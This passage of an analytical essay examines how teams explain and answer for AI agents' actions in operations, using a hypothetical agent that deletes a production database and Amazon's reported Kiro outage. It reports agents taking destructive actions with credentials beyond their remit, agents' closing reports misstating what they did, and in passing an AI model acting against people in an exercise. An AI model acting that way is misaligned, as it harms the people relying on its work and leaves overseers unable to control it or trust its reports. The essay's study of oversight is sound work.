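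Customers of closed models don't have this option. The security company Mitiga, which sells monitoring products and would benefit from such data, complained in *J-Space, Ten Weeks On* that the AI labs still offered no feed of internal readings. A provider could help without handing over activations, because it holds the weights and may have kept the old model versions and the original reasoning. It could rerun a customer's saved conversation with the edits the customer asks for, including edits to the encrypted reasoning, and report how often the agent took the same action. The shop might learn that the agent still deleted `orders-db` in 13 of 20 reruns after the provider removed the sentence about age. The provider could also send translations of the activations at the moment of the deletion, along with the translation tool's error rate. The counts would be easier for the shop to check than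 the translations, because it could repeat some of the reruns itself.

Such a report would come from a company explaining its own product's mistake. After serious incidents, outsiders sometimes also investigate. AISI (2026) published its own inquiry into why Mythos 5 had acted against real people in the institute's exercise, and Anthropic published one the same day. Even in a major investigation, investigators may not look inside the model. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's and OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face attack and found no sign that anyone had examined the main model's activations.

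## What makes an explanation useful to an on-call engineer

An explanation is operationally adequate if it lets the team make the decision it faces in the time it has. Forty reruns would help the shop's reviewer, but an engineer whose checkout has just failed can't wait for them. A faithful explanation can also be inadequate. "The agent chose the older volume because the runbook allows the removal of old volumes" might be an accurate account of what drove the model, but an engineer who read it before the deletion could easily have approved the command, because it omits which environment the volume belongs to.

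### Four decisions about one deletion

The shop's team may have to decide whether to approve the command, whether to stop the agent, how to reverse the damage and how to prevent a repeat.

| Decision | What the team needs to know | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The exact target, its environment and whether anyone could restore it | Why the agent picked it |
| Stop | Whether the agent is still running and what else it can reach | Why it deleted this volume |
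| Reverse | Every change the agent made, in order, and which copies survive | Why it made those changes |
| Prevent a repeat | Which names, instructions or missing labels made the deletion more likely | Nothing, but the team has days to find out |

The agent's stated reason can still help the engineer who has to approve the command, even if it isn't what led the model to propose it. If the request describes `orders-db` as an old staging copy, for example, the engineer can check whether it is one.

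The decision to stop an agent depends even less on its reasons, because the engineer can usually only let it continue or abort the run. *From Watching to Steering* (2026), which presents a tool for intervening partway through a run, observes that when an agent strays from its goal, people typically have to abort the run and start again. The shop would have to repeat some work after an unnecessary stop, but it could lose another database if the engineer stops the agent too late. Stopping is riskier if the agent is halfway through moving data between volumes, but even then the engineer needs to know which step it has reached rather than why it started the move.

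To reverse the damage, the engineer needs a complete list of changes, and the agent's closing report is a poor source for one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents in their own projects. The agent's final message mentioned about one action in eleven. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem because it counts file reads, which nobody has to undo, and leaves out earlier messages, which may have covered some of the missing actions. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log of its actions. An engineer who relied on such a report might try to undo a change the agent never made and miss one that it did.

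A narrower credential would prevent a repeat of this deletion regardless of why the agent did it, but the agent would keep choosing the wrong volumes. It might next make a mistake that the credential has to allow, such as deleting the only copy of some test data in staging. To change what the agent chooses, the team needs to know which factors determined its choice.

### Explaining a fault and explaining a choice

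Agents can already give on-call engineers useful explanations, at least of what has gone wrong in a service. *OpsAgent* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnostic system built on a fairly small open-weight model. One agent works out when the trouble began, another identifies the type of fault, and a third looks for the faulty component. The agents criticise one another's answers, and the final report includes their evidence, reasoning and criticisms. Engineers then carry out the repair.

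OpsAgent handled 10,492 incidents in 53 days at the computer maker Lenovo. It correctly diagnosed 84% of them, as the engineers' repairs confirmed. About 70% of the incidents were routine, and it was right on 97% of these but on 54% of the rest, even though it could analyse an incident again, up to three times, if the first diagnosis failed.

In one case, requests to an order-processing application kept failing. OpsAgent reported that disk use on a database machine had risen sharply, that the machine's log contained "No space left on device" errors, and that calls to it had slowed. An engineer cleared obsolete files and enlarged the disk, and the application recovered. The engineer could check each piece of evidence on the machine. If the disk was full, the explanation of the fault was correct, even if the model had reached it by chance.

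Suppose OpsAgent had also chosen which files to delete, and had chosen badly. The same report would still explain the outage well, but it would explain the deletion poorly, because a full disk doesn't explain why the agent chose those particular files. The shop's agent could also explain the failed checkout very well: the order service can't find its volume, and the storage log shows that someone deleted it two minutes earlier. The on-call engineer could use that to start restoring the service, but the reviewer still wouldn't know why the agent had picked `orders-db`. So a team that has learned to trust an agent's diagnoses doesn't yet have a reason to trust the agent's explanations of its own choices.

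Three engineers who used OpsAgent at Lenovo rated 150 of its reports on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.6 for consistency, 4.3 for clarity, 4.7 for relevance and 4.0 for rationality. These are good marks from people who needed the reports for their work, but they measure the impressions of three people at one company. If the sample was typical, about 24 of the reports contained a wrong diagnosis, and Luo and colleagues don't say whether those got lower marks. They also trained the system partly on another model's scores for the same four qualities, so it had learned to write reports that score well on them.

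Luo and colleagues write that a diagnosis alone was "often insufficient" for engineers to trust and act on. The engineers wanted clear evidence and reasoning they could follow. A report with both could help even when its diagnosis was wrong, because engineers didn't have to search the raw data by hand. This is plausible, but it is the researchers' impression from the deployment. They didn't test whether engineers given the full report acted sooner or made fewer mistakes than engineers given only the diagnosis.

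### Tools for finding where an agent failed

Other researchers have built tools for people who need to repair the agents themselves. In *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people at a multinational company, most of them developers, who worked with groups of agents. The interviewees wanted a clear picture of the workflow, a way to tell which agent had caused a failure, and checks on what each agent produced. One complained that agents keep going "even though nothing went right".

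The resulting tool, XAGEN, turns the log into a flowchart, lets people comment on each output, and uses a language model to judge whether each task met its goal. Eight people from the company tried it on two faulty workflows, one that designed a web page and one that wrote part of an academic paper. They rated it above a combination of raw logs and a commercial dashboard for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart best, and some copied the language model's comments straight into the agents' instructions. But Wang and colleagues collected only ratings, and left it to future work to measure how quickly people find errors and how often they fix them correctly.

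*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) measured speed and accuracy. Ten software developers each saw three failed runs by a coding agent, one in each of the forms below. The structured report contained a diagram of the run, an explanation of the failure and suggested repairs.

| What the developers saw | Accuracy in finding the root cause | Time to understand | Confidence out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
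| Raw trace | 42% | 8.4 minutes | 3.2 |
| Trace and a general chatbot's explanation | 68% | 5.2 minutes | 4.8 |
| Structured report | 89% | 3.0 minutes | 6.1 |

Ten people without an engineering job improved even more, from 18% with the raw trace to 76% with the report. In this study, confidence and accuracy rose together. However, Joshi tested his own tool on a small group, and the failures were unusually easy to explain. Of the 32 he collected, 18 came from agents that had run out of permitted attempts, and in some runs he had set the limit at one or two. Such a limit is visible in the run's settings, whereas the shop's agent left no such plain sign of why it preferred one volume to the other.

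### When an explanation makes a wrong action look right

An explanation can also do harm by persuading an engineer to approve an action they would otherwise have questioned. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept wrong output from an AI system. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured overreliance by asking high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to exam questions that most of them couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong. A separate group of 25 participants saw each kind of explanation.

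| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support this only weakly. Written reasoning helped people recognise right answers and made no difference to how many wrong ones they accepted. With one-sided arguments, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose by only four percentage points. Arguments for and against the answer look more promising, since people who read them accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than people who saw no explanation. The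 groups were small, though, so chance could account for much of the difference.

More worryingly, their participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the first model had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for that model's own reasoning. A different model had written the arguments after the event, so they could not show the first model's process. Feeling that one understands a model after reading such a text is an illusion of explainability. The shop's reviewer runs the same risk when reading the agent's apology.

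People's ratings of how well they understand a system are weak evidence that an explanation works. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people felt they understood an AI system better, and trusted it more, when charts of its decisions came with text written by a language model. The study measured perceived understanding and trust, both of which could rise even if the text were wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without weighing its content.

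Reviewing an agent's run is closer to an on-call engineer's job than marking exam answers is. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used an agent that carries out tasks on websites. In the first study, one participant believed a log entry saying the agent had added three items to a food order, although the basket in the browser held only two.

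In the second study, participants checked finished runs using different summaries. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable. The shop's run would also look reasonable in a flowchart, which would show that the agent read the runbook, listed the volumes, found a credential, deleted a volume and confirmed that it was gone. XAGEN's users may have had good reasons to like their flowchart, but this kind of display can hide a mistake within a single step.

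For the third study, the researchers linked each item on the checklist to highlighted passages and screenshots from the run. Twelve new participants judged four runs with this display and four with the ordinary one. They were right in 37 of 48 cases with the new display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one. They spotted errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in that judgement with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual lists and summaries of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability".

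They suspect that the checklist's green ticks added to this false confidence. A requirement got a tick if the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even when it hadn't. Like the label Self Grounded in Vineis and colleagues' proposed method, a tick could be based only on the agent's own claim, in this case that `orders-db` was a staging copy.

None of these participants was an on-call engineer approving a command on a live system. An on-call engineer knows the systems better and might remember that `orders-db` is production. But the engineer may also be handling an outage at four in the morning, after approving 50 similar requests that turned out fine. We can't tell from these studies which difference matters more.

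### Evidence that an engineer can check

Explanations may fall short when people can't easily check them. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that picks out the web pages an agent's answer depended on, restores each page to the state the agent saw, and highlights the relevant parts. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with the tool and four with an ordinary chat display that linked to the sources. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could correct them.

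| Result | Ordinary display | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reach a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct final answers | 42 of 56 | 46 of 56 |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence out of 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The time saved is statistically significant and would matter to someone handling an outage, but the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. As in the checklist study, confidence rose far more clearly than accuracy. Some participants used the highlighted pages to check the answer, but others only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps, without asking whether those steps were correct.

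The tool also makes missing evidence visible. When an agent answers from general knowledge without consulting any page, there is no page to display. In the shop's case, the space beside the claim that `orders-db` belongs to staging would be empty. This works only if the software can distinguish evidence from the agent's own words. About 16% of the passages that *HANSEL* highlighted were not valid evidence, in some cases because the model selecting them treated reasoning as page content.

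People who work with agents often say they care more about results and evidence than about an account of the agent's process. People interviewed for XAGEN asked for checks on outputs. Participants in the *HANSEL* study rated the usefulness of highlighted evidence 4.8 out of 5, and that of the step-by-step record of the agent's actions only 3.4. QCon San Francisco's *Observability* (2026), a summary of a talk by the engineer Rachael Wonnacott, proposes asking what an agent can "safely decide without a human". She compares a specification of what should exist with measurements from the running system. Honeycomb's *Good Agents Need Good Managers* (2026) lists gradually earned trust and signals from a whole fleet of agents among the lessons of a company event. Honeycomb sells monitoring, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

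Explanations should still include some of the agent's reasoning. Lenovo's engineers wanted to follow it, and some participants in the web-agent studies struggled to judge a result when the display showed little of how the agent had reached it. Reasoning is useful to an engineer in a hurry when it points to something they can look up.

For the shop, these findings suggest an approval request along the following lines:

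- **Action:** delete the volume `orders-db`
- **In use by:** the checkout service
- **Last written to:** four seconds ago
- **Way to undo it:** none
- **Agent's reason:** old staging copy
- **Evidence that it belongs to staging:** none found

The harness should get the second, third and fourth lines from the storage system, so that they don't depend on what the agent wrote. The last line gives the argument against the action, because arguments against an answer helped the exam participants reject wrong ones. An engineer could refuse this request within seconds without knowing why the agent picked the volume. But somebody has to decide in advance which facts the harness should look up for each kind of action, which is easy for deleting a volume and much harder for an operation the team has never seen an agent attempt.

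## Whether responsibility depends on knowing the reasons

An engineer can refuse a dangerous request without knowing why the agent made it. It is less clear whether a company can take responsibility for a deletion it can't fully explain. The company has to tell its customers something, and "we don't know why the agent did it" may sound as though nobody is responsible.

### What accountability involves

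In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union's institutions, but his definition also fits a company. The forum can be a manager, a journalist, a court or an auditor. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. They only have to be possible, because that possibility makes an account more than a voluntary statement.

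Transparency alone doesn't meet this definition. If the shop published the whole execution trace, anyone could read it, but no one in particular would be in a position to question the shop and judge its replies.

The agent can't be the actor either, because it has nothing to lose and so a judgement against it has no force. The actor has to be a person or an organisation.

People also use "responsible" to mean several different things, and only some of them depend on the agent's reasons.

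| Kind of responsibility | What it means for the shop | Does it require the agent's reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Somebody must explain the deletion and take questions about it | In part: the shop must explain its own decisions and say what it knows about the agent's choice |
| Blame | Somebody did wrong and has no good excuse | Indirectly: the reasons can help show whether a person should have foreseen the mistake |
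| Liability | Somebody must pay for the loss | That depends on whether the law asks about fault |
| Duty to repair | Somebody must restore the orders and prevent a repeat | Not to restore the orders, but often to prevent a repeat |

These responsibilities can fall to different parties. The storage company might restore the orders, an insurer might pay for the loss, and the shop's chief executive might answer to customers, even if nobody deserves blame.

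### The argument from missing reasons

The case for thinking that accountability fails without reasons runs as follows:

1. To hold anyone to account for an action, we need an explanation of why it happened.
2. The agent chose the action, so the explanation has to give the agent's reasons.
3. Nobody can recover those reasons.
4. So nobody can properly hold anyone to account for the action.

The first premise is plausible. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes the actor's duty as "a reason-giving requirement", and it would be strange to judge what someone did without asking why. The third premise is too strong as a general claim, because reruns can sometimes identify the deciding factors. But it may hold for a particular incident if the provider has withdrawn the model or nobody saved the context.

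The argument goes wrong in moving from the first premise to the second. Bovens requires actors to explain their own conduct. The shop's conduct includes giving an agent a command line, leaving a powerful credential where the agent could find it, and letting it delete volumes without approval. People made those decisions and can give their reasons. The shop should also explain the agent's choice as far as it can. Even if it can only say "we don't know why the agent picked this volume, and we had let it choose", it has explained part of its own conduct and given the customer grounds for judging it harshly.

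### The responsibility gap

In a better-known argument, Matthias (*The responsibility gap*, 2004) reaches a similar conclusion from a lack of control. He holds that people are justly responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do. The operator accepts responsibility by using the machine as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. But a machine that learns while it works changes its own behaviour, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

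In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. Matthias argues that nobody had enough control to be responsible for this, and he calls such cases a responsibility gap. He doesn't think society can avoid them by giving up learning machines, because simpler machines can't do the same work.

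Failing to predict an action is different from failing to explain it. The shop might know from tests that its agent deletes the wrong volume once in 50 runs, but not know why. Or it might work out the reason for a deletion that nobody could have predicted. Finding the agent's reasons afterwards therefore wouldn't close the gap that Matthias describes.

Matthias also seems too quick to excuse people who can't predict a particular error. He says that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, errors are still possible, so the figure doesn't help to settle responsibility. But someone who drives a car whose brakes fail once in 50 trips is to blame for the crash, even if they couldn't have predicted which trip would end in one. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

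Operations teams can also choose how much control to give up. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The investigating agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the on-call engineer decides what to do about its diagnosis. The operator of a Mars rover, another of Matthias's examples, can't supervise it as closely because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

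Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only a gap in culpability, where everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. They add three others:

- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain to one another what they did with an opaque system, as when a doctor can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation of a public agency's decision.
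- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or use a system aren't aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

Like the doctor, the shop's engineer has to explain a result she produced through a system she can't see into. She can still say what she asked for and what she checked. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies and companies created gaps in culpability long before machines could learn. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

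### Accountability without the agent's reasons

Alexey Grigorev, a software engineer, answered for an agent's action by explaining his own actions, which he could do without knowing the agent's reasons. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it began destroying the live system, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the software to treat live systems as safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He wrote that he had relied too much on the agent, and that letting it both make and carry out the changes had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

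The law can also require compensation without establishing why the harm happened. Under strict liability, a party must compensate for certain kinds of harm even if it wasn't at fault. In England, for example, the keeper of a tiger is generally liable if it injures someone, and the victim doesn't have to prove why it attacked. A similar rule for agents would help the shop's customers, though they would still need evidence that the agent caused their loss. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on liability law alone, because it doesn't show how people's moral and social practices should change. For example, a shop could pay every claim without doing anything to prevent more databases from being deleted.

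Another approach is to verify the procedure instead of explaining each decision. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) propose that an authority making automated decisions, such as granting visas or selecting taxpayers for audit, commit to its decision rule in advance by publishing a cryptographic seal of it. The authority could later prove, without revealing the rule, that it had applied it to a particular person. The shop could use similar methods to show that its harness had required approval for every deletion. But the agent followed no fixed rule when it chose `orders-db`, so the proof would cover only the controls around that choice. It also wouldn't show that the controls were good enough, since a harness could correctly apply a policy that lets an agent delete anything it describes as old.

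Medicine offers a precedent for relying on things that nobody can fully explain. In a 2019 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. He argues that when we don't fully understand causes, evidence that a treatment works can matter more than an explanation of how it works. A doctor who prescribes a well-tested drug can defend the decision even if the patient reacts badly.

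To defend its decision in the same way, the shop would need evidence that its agent usually deletes the right volume under similar conditions, including when the volumes have no labels. A drug also stays the same, whereas a provider can update a model, which can make last month's tests a poor guide to what the agent will do. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, 2023) think that opaque medical AI does create responsibility gaps. They propose that the people involved voluntarily accept some responsibility for harm even where they aren't strictly to blame. The shop could do this by promising in advance to answer for whatever its agent does.

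### Blaming the nearest person

These approaches can give the customer an answer and compensation, but they don't identify what to fix. They also allow the company to blame whoever was closest to the accident. In her 2019 paper "Moral Crumple Zones," the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. She argues that blaming the pilots overlooked how automation had left them less prepared to take over.

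On-call engineers could easily end up in this position. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond to alerts first and page a person only when they can't solve the problem. Tane has founded a company on this idea. Hochstein likens these agents to the automation in control systems and considers them the most complex software people have ever built. Under Tane's proposal, engineers would take over the hardest incidents, perhaps after an agent had already changed the system. Even the cautious arrangement Somarouthu describes carries some of this risk. In his example, the agent wrote a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and the engineer replied with one sentence. If the diagnosis had been wrong, it would have been unfair to blame the outcome on the engineer's reply alone.

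The shop has what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, because different people named the volumes, wrote the runbook, created the credential and gave the agent its task. An outside forum can avoid sorting out their contributions by holding the company to account as a whole, or by making its most senior person answer for everyone. But Bovens thinks that if individuals are to be punished, it is fairer to judge each by what they contributed. To do that, the shop would need to know whether the runbook affected the agent's choice. Customers can therefore hold the shop to account without knowing the agent's reasons, but the shop will find it harder to divide blame fairly among its staff.

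### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in a region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, make changes, and that it had determined the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, from the same report, that the agent had its operator's permissions and that the engineer hadn't needed the second person's approval such changes would normally require.

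Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role (a set of permissions) was misconfigured, and the company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that AI tools' involvement was a "coincidence". But Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out.

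Both accounts could be true, because the newspaper's is about why someone or something tried to delete the environment rather than repair it, while Amazon's is about why the attempt succeeded rather than failing with an access error. Similarly, the credential in the shop's incident helps explain the damage but not why that volume was chosen.

A misconfigured role therefore doesn't establish that the cause was "not AI", because the outage may have required both the role and the agent's choice. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but a person might not have chosen to. The newspaper's account could also be wrong about the agent's reason, since its anonymous sources may have taken it from the agent's own text, which might not have given the real one. Rebuilding an environment is also sometimes a sensible repair.

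A few facts would help to show how much each account explains:

| What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the engineer asked for the deletion, approved it or learned of it afterwards | If the engineer asked for it, Kiro carried out a person's choice |
| Whether Kiro requested authorisation, as Amazon says it does by default | If it did, somebody approved the deletion; if not, somebody had changed the setting or the safeguard failed |
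| Who configured the role, and what it should have allowed | The "user" in "user error" could be the engineer running Kiro or whoever set the permissions |
| Whether Kiro's context identified the environment as live | If it didn't, a clear label might have prevented the deletion |
| How often Kiro chooses deletion in reruns, and how often engineers do when given the same task | A large difference would count against calling the AI's involvement a coincidence |

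After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Decoder says this fits poorly with a simple user error, but a second reviewer could catch a bad command from either a person or an agent, so the change is consistent with both accounts.

Other people's decisions also belong in the explanation. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders had set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro and were tracking its adoption closely. Someone could ask them why they promoted the tool before requiring peer review, even if no one ever learns why Kiro acted as it did. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that this outage and another involving an AI tool were "entirely foreseeable". If so, those leaders would find it harder to argue that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour. Amazon denies that the second incident affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire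 that it happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon reviews such incidents through an internal process called Correction of Error, and its reviewers may know the answers to most of these questions. The public has only the company's statement and what the newspaper's sources said. Journalists can serve as a forum in Bovens's sense, since they can question Amazon and damage its reputation, but they can't make it release the review.

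### The deleted reference to AI

A similar dispute, over Amazon's retail website, followed in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed that reference before the meeting. According to Nolan, CNBC also saw internal documents with the original wording and reported the deletion.

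Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, none involved AI-written code, and AWS wasn't affected. The deleted reference is therefore not evidence about the Cost Explorer outage, but it does show that people inside Amazon at first considered AI relevant to the retail incidents.

In the one incident that Amazon says involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company still says the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. Again, this explains how far the damage spread but not the action that started it. If the engineer wouldn't have made the change without the advice, the advice was a deciding factor.

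We don't know why someone deleted the reference. The deletion may have been a fair correction, since one incident doesn't establish a pattern. But removing a possible cause from a review makes it less likely that anyone will test it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools*, the notes also listed the use of generative AI tools without fully established safeguards as a contributing factor, which would have given the reviewers something specific to improve.

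Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* accuses Amazon of blaming its engineers to protect its AI products. The public evidence doesn't establish that motive, and in March Amazon blamed its own systems as well as an engineer's error. But both of Amazon's statements are more specific about human mistakes than about the AI tools' role, which is the pattern Elish warns about.

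### Blameless reviews

Many operations teams try to avoid this pattern by holding blameless reviews. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and Google recommended it in its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. Reviewers assume that the people involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, then ask what made the action look right at the time. This encourages candour, because engineers who fear punishment may leave out details the team needs. It also directs attention to conditions the team can change. If the shop dismissed its engineer and kept the vague runbook, the next engineer could have the same accident.

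Looking for the conditions that contributed to a failure works just as well when an agent is involved. An inquiry can stop too early at "the AI made a mistake" or "it wasn't the AI", just as it can at "human error". A blameless review of the Cost Explorer outage could list the misconfigured role, the lack of a second approval and any decision by Kiro to delete the environment, without choosing one of them as the real cause.

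A promise not to punish makes people more candid, but it won't make an agent's account more reliable. The engineers around the agent may have to admit that they approved a request without reading it or switched off a safeguard, and they are more likely to do so if they won't lose their jobs over it.

Reviewers can ask a person why an action looked right, but with an agent they have to rely mainly on its recorded context and on reruns. They may also conclude that the model is unsuitable and replace it. A review that avoids blaming people can still fault a product, but it should also ask why the team chose that model and gave it the job.

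Blameless reviews still commonly assign each repair to a named person, and they don't remove the company's obligations to people outside it. The shop can promise not to punish its engineer for what she says in the review, but it still has to answer to the customer whose order it lost.

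## What records and rules can require of those who run agents

The shop may never be able to tell its customer why the agent chose `orders-db`, but if it kept the right records, it can say who was in charge of the agent, what the agent could do, what it did and how the shop is putting things right. Auditors, regulators and business customers can demand this account in advance, because it depends on the company's decisions, not on what happens inside the model.

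### What to have in place before a run

| Record or control | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Who answers for the agent and can switch it off | Who contributed to a particular mistake |
| A separate identity for the agent | That the agent, not an engineer, issued a command | Why it issued the command |
| The permissions in force at the time | How much damage the agent could have done | Why it used them as it did |
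| The instruction and context as the model received them | What information the agent had | Which parts of it mattered |
| Approvals | Who allowed the action, and what they saw first | Whether they checked it |
| Tamper-resistant logs outside the agent's reach | What happened and in what order | Anything nobody recorded |
| Model and harness versions | What to use in a rerun | Whether the provider still offers that model |
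| A tested way to reverse the action | That the team can repair the damage, and how quickly | Why the damage happened |

If an agent deletes the database through an engineer's account, the log appears to show that the engineer did it. Giving the agent its own identity prevents this, but only while the agent uses that identity. The shop's agent used a credential it had found, so the storage log would show that credential's name. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends keeping credentials and general command lines away from the model. Every request would go through software that checks it against policy and records where it came from.

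An approval record should include the request as the engineer saw it. An engineer who approved deleting "an old staging copy" made a different decision from one who also saw that the checkout service was using the volume.

Records should also show when information is missing. The survey proposes noting whether each of an agent's queries returned complete evidence. A reviewer could then tell whether a volume had no label or the tool had failed to return it.

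A team should test how it reverses an agent's actions by checking the service afterwards, because a storage system can report a successful restore while an online shop's checkout is still failing. An undo can also bring back less than the agent removed. For example, restoring last night's backup doesn't recover this morning's orders.

None of these items shows why the agent acted, but a company that doesn't keep the context and the exact versions may be unable to test a suspected reason by rerunning the agent.

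### How much authority the evidence supports

The same survey examines what a team should know before it lets an agent do more. It ranks systems by the most they did in tests without a new human decision, whatever their designers intended. Its audit covers 22 systems that use language models.

| Level | What the system does | Systems audited |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Scores or ranks data that people give it | 0 |
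| L1 | Retrieves information, explains and recommends | 14 |
| L2 | Chooses its own queries but changes nothing | 6 |
| L3 | Carries out a limited action that a person has approved | 0 |
| L4 | Carries out limited actions under a policy set in advance | 2 |

The survey grades the evidence separately, by the strongest kind of test that anyone has reported.

| Grade | Kind of evidence | What it can show |
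|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept or untested proposal | That the design is feasible |
| E1 | A benchmark, often with planted faults | How accurate systems are compared with one another, but not how they handle natural failures |
| E2 | Past production incidents, analysed offline | How a system handles realistic cases, though with hindsight |
| E3 | A deployment or user study | That people use the system, but not that outcomes improved |
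| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Whether recovery improved, and what harm the system did |

Twelve of the 22 systems have E3 evidence, mostly for advice or investigation. Only two can change a live system. Nissist carries out steps from troubleshooting guides when its software supports them and passes the rest to an engineer. Its evidence is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS repairs faults and can roll back its own changes, but its evidence comes from benchmarks. Its safety guarantee also assumes that nothing else is changing the system at the same time and that every undo restores the earlier state exactly.

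Neither has E4 evidence. Narya, which predates language-model agents, is the only system in the wider literature covered by the survey that does. It predicts failures in cloud machines and takes preventive steps from a short list, and its results cover 15 months in production. According to the survey, evidence is scarcer for systems with more authority because testing real actions exposes customers to the mistakes the test is meant to measure.

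The L3 row is empty, even though AWS and Microsoft both sell agents that act once a person approves. The audit covers a selection of published research and excludes claims that rest only on marketing, so the vendors may have unpublished test results. The empty row doesn't show that these products are unsafe, but a customer who wants independent evidence about such a product will find little in this literature.

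A grade applies only to the part that was tested. AWS's figures on faster investigations are no evidence that its agent makes changes safely. A diagnostic score also depends on how strict the test is. On one benchmark the survey cites, systems named the right service in 76.0% of cases, but traced a correct path to the fault in 61.5% and found every root cause in 20.7%. A high grade does not mean a good result, since a controlled comparison could earn one even if it showed that an agent makes outages worse.

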